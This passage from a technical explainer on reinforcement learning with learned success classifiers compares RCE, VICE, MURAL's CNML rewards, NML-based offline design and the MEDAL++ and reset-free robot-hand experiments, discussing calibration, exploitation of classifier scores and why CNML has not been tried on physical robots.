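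Eysenbach and colleagues compared RCE with VICE and several other methods on seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples for each. They scored the agents by the tasks' own rewards, which none of the agents received. RCE did best on all seven, and no other method made any progress on picking an object out of a bin or hammering a nail. On three further tasks with camera images, the other methods learned to reach for objects more slowly than RCE, and only RCE made progress on clearing an object off a table. The paper gives these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

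RCE therefore beat VICE by a wide margin without estimating uncertainty. MURAL also beat VICE, but RCE's result shows that a method can do so for other reasons. Comparing MURAL directly with RCE would be far more informative, especially in a maze where the agent has to explore for a long time before its first success.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that RCE's predictions are poorly calibrated, even though its policies work well. An agent can choose well as long as better actions get higher predictions, even if those predictions don't match real frequencies. For example, doubling all the odds would not change which action the agent chooses.

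### Can success examples give a calibrated score?

No classifier can guarantee calibrated probabilities from success examples alone, because by Bayes' rule they don't determine the probability of success unless we also know how often the user met each state.

Suppose the user photographs the door from two positions, A and B, and neither view quite shows whether the door has reached 45 degrees. The user succeeds in all 10 attempts photographed from A and in 10 of the 100 photographed from B. The true success rates are 100% and 10%, but the program receives only photographs of successes, so it gets 10 from each position.

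If the classifier treats the two views separately, CNML gives both a score of 11/12, or about 0.92, before the agent has seen either. After the agent has seen each view 90 times, both scores fall to 11/102, or about 0.11. That is badly wrong for A. It is nearly right for B, but only because the agent happened to see B as often as the user failed there. Collecting more success examples in the same way would not help, because the missing information is about the failures.

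CNML's two refits account for uncertainty about a state's label given the data, but not for uncertainty about how the user collected the data. Anyone who calls a CNML reward calibrated therefore also assumes something about the user's behaviour.

The usual assumption is that the user visits each state as often as it occurs in the agent's data. Eysenbach and colleagues describe how this can fail in a cleaning task. A person tends to put things on shelves at eye level, while a robot mostly handles the shelves near the floor. The robot would infer that the high shelves are more satisfactory, even though they may be much harder for it to reach.

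The problem is smaller if the state fully determines success. In the simulated door task, the state includes the door's angle, so every correct success example has a success probability of 1, however often the user tried. But CNML then has a different error, because its score for a truly successful state falls as the agent keeps visiting it.

Eysenbach and colleagues also consider an agent that prepares for the worst. If q(s) is the share of success examples at state s and π(s) is the agent's discounted share of visits there, choosing the least favourable user makes the agent's estimated success proportional to

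(Σ √(q(s) π(s)))².

The paper prints this without the square, which doesn't change the best policy. The value is highest when the agent visits states in the same proportions as they appear in the examples. With 150 different examples, an agent that stays at one of them gets 1/150 of the maximum.

MURAL with balanced sampling gives such an agent a reward almost as low, about 0.008. That looked like a defect in the door task, where one good arm position is enough. The worst-case argument offers a possible reason to spread out, because the agent would still succeed if some examples were mislabelled. Whether that is worth the extra movement depends on how much we trust the examples.

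### The same uncertainty used as a warning

In reinforcement learning, CNML's scores of one half usually attract the agent to unfamiliar states. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2021), Justin Fu and Sergey Levine instead used normalized maximum likelihood to discourage the choice of unfamiliar inputs.

In their problem, a program has to propose a better design using only a fixed record of designs and their measured scores, such as the shapes of simulated robots and how well they moved. It can't test any more designs. If it searches for the design that an ordinary model rates highest, it tends to find one that the model overrates, which is the same kind of exploitation as before but by a search algorithm instead of the agent.

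Fu and Levine divide the range of possible scores into bins. For each candidate design, they refit a model once per bin, labeling the candidate with that bin. They then normalize the resulting probabilities and use them to compute the average score. If the design is unlike any in the recorded data, every bin fits about equally well, so the average is near the middle of the range.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the best recorded design scored 0.8. An ordinary model might give a strange design 0.95, so the search would choose it. NML would give it about 0.5, so the search would stay closer to designs that are known to work.

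The same score of 0.5 has opposite effects because the alternatives differ. A MURAL agent that hasn't found the goal has mostly seen states that score near zero, so it seeks out states that score 0.5. The design program already has options that score 0.8, so it avoids those that score 0.5. CNML can protect against exploitation when better-scoring alternatives are available, but there usually aren't any early in a difficult exploration task.

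The consequences of a mistake also differ. An agent that visits a disappointing state can add it to the negative examples, but the design program gets no new measurements. Fu and Levine's method therefore supports using NML for caution, but doesn't show that an agent can safely use it to explore.

### A robot hand without resets

The best evidence for success classifiers on physical robots comes from VICE. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) used it in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* to train a robotic hand with three fingers and nine joints. The hand had to turn a valve to a set angle and slide beads along a rod, using only camera images.

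People provided 200 images of success for each task, which took less than an hour, and then left the robot to practise. Nobody reset the valve or the beads between attempts. The reward was the classifier's log-odds, without VICE's term for the policy's action probability. The classifier used mixup to smooth its scores.

In simulation, an agent learning without resets to reposition an object got it close to the goal during training, but its final policy did unexpectedly badly when the object started elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues think this happened because the agent had spent nearly all its time at the goal.

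Their solution was to alternate between two policies. One learns to complete the task, and the other receives only a novelty bonus from random network distillation, so it moves the object into unfamiliar positions. The first policy then has to complete the task from there.

On the physical hand, this system succeeded from nearly all starting positions, while VICE without the second policy failed from most of them. After about 20 hours, the system moved the beads correctly in more than 80% of ten trials, compared with 10% for a random policy. One of the two tasks took about 5 hours to learn and the other about 17, but the paper's captions are inconsistent about which.

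These results suggest a limit to combining exploration and guidance in a single reward. With balanced sampling, a CNML agent gains little reward by leaving states like the success examples, so it would rarely practise from anywhere else unless someone reset the task. Zhu and colleagues' second policy does leave those states, because it earns no reward for completing the task.

Learning was also slower with the learned reward than with the true reward. In the simulated repositioning task, with object positions as input and regular resets, VICE needed about 700,000 steps to get close to the goal, compared with about 200,000 for the true reward. Without resets, VICE needed 1 million steps and the true reward 500,000. A better classifier could close much of this gap, but the physical experiment doesn't test that, because both systems used VICE.

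### A robot arm that does and undoes its tasks

Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) argue in *Self-Improving Robots* that a policy that looks for novelty scales badly. It can work well for a robot hand above a valve, but in a larger space it can carry the robot farther and farther from the states that matter. In their simulated tasks, their new method, MEDAL++, improved faster than Zhu and colleagues' system.

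MEDAL++ also alternates between two policies, one that does the task and one that undoes it by returning to the kinds of states an expert passed through. For each task, people recorded 50 demonstrations of doing it and 50 of undoing it. The last few states of the demonstrations of doing the task serve as the success examples.

Sharma and colleagues expected the reward to vanish, because separating early failures from successes is much easier than learning to succeed. They took several steps to stop the classifier from becoming too sharp:

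- Mixup smooths its scores, as it did for the robot hand.
- Random crops and shifts of the images give it more varied training data.
- *Spectral normalization* limits how quickly its output can change as the input changes, much as the cap on the slope did in the corridor example.
- The program updates it less often than the policy.

Their reward is −log(1 − C), where C is the classifier's score. As C goes from 0.001 to 0.01, the reward rises only from 0.001 to 0.01, whereas the log-odds rise by 2.3. The reward climbs steeply as C approaches 1, from 0.69 at C = 0.5 to 4.6 at C = 0.99. It therefore gives hardly any guidance when scores are low, which makes it especially important to keep the classifier smooth.

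The robot, a Franka arm with two cameras, trained for 10 to 30 hours per task. Sharma and colleagues compared the resulting policy with one trained only to copy the demonstrations. Each success rate comes from 50 trials.

| Task | Copying demonstrations | MEDAL++ |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cube, familiar starting positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasp a cube, new starting positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hang a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
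| Cover a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Insert a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

The gains are too large to be due to chance in the trials, although Sharma and colleagues chose the best saved version of each policy, which somewhat raises the numbers in both columns. The robot also learned to retry after a missed grasp, while the copying policy tended to continue as if it were holding the cloth.

Practice with a classifier reward clearly helped, but the robot also had a lot of other help. The program kept training the policy to imitate the demonstrations, and people still reset the scene about once an hour. In simulation, the policy did about as well with the learned reward as with the true one, but the demonstrations mattered more with the learned reward, perhaps because its signal was noisier. The demonstrations provided much of the exploration that a CNML reward is supposed to encourage.

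Neither robot study counted how often the classifier gave high scores to failures. Sharma and colleagues argue that on-policy negatives make VICE harder to exploit than a frozen classifier. Their success rates suggest that exploitation wasn't severe enough to stop the robot from learning these tasks, but the rates don't show how many of the remaining failures it caused.

### Current robots and the missing CNML test

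PAKT and VLAW, two of the recent robot systems described earlier, handle uncertain scores by rewarding only those above a high cut-off. A score of one half therefore earns no reward, whereas in MURAL it can be the best reward available. A cut-off is reasonable if the robot already succeeds sometimes. A robot that has never succeeded would get no reward and would need demonstrations or some other way to explore.

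None of these physical robots learned from a CNML reward. MURAL, OUTPACE and Diversify and Conquer ran only in simulation, and the hand and the arm used versions of VICE.

Scoring time alone doesn't explain the absence. MEDAL++ collected about 300,000 steps per task over 10 to 30 hours. Meta-NML needed 0.009 seconds per state in the mazes, and at that speed scoring each step once would take 45 minutes. A classifier for camera images would be slower, and meta-NML would also have to repeat its meta-training as the data changed.

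The distance kernel is probably a bigger obstacle, because it would need a learned representation to work on images. Each observation on the Franka arm included two colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, or 60,000 numbers. MEDAL++ keeps updating its image encoder during training, so the distances between encoded images would change too. Zhu and colleagues' full system trains an encoder in advance and then freezes it, which would suit a kernel better, but they didn't use that encoder in their experiments on the physical hand.
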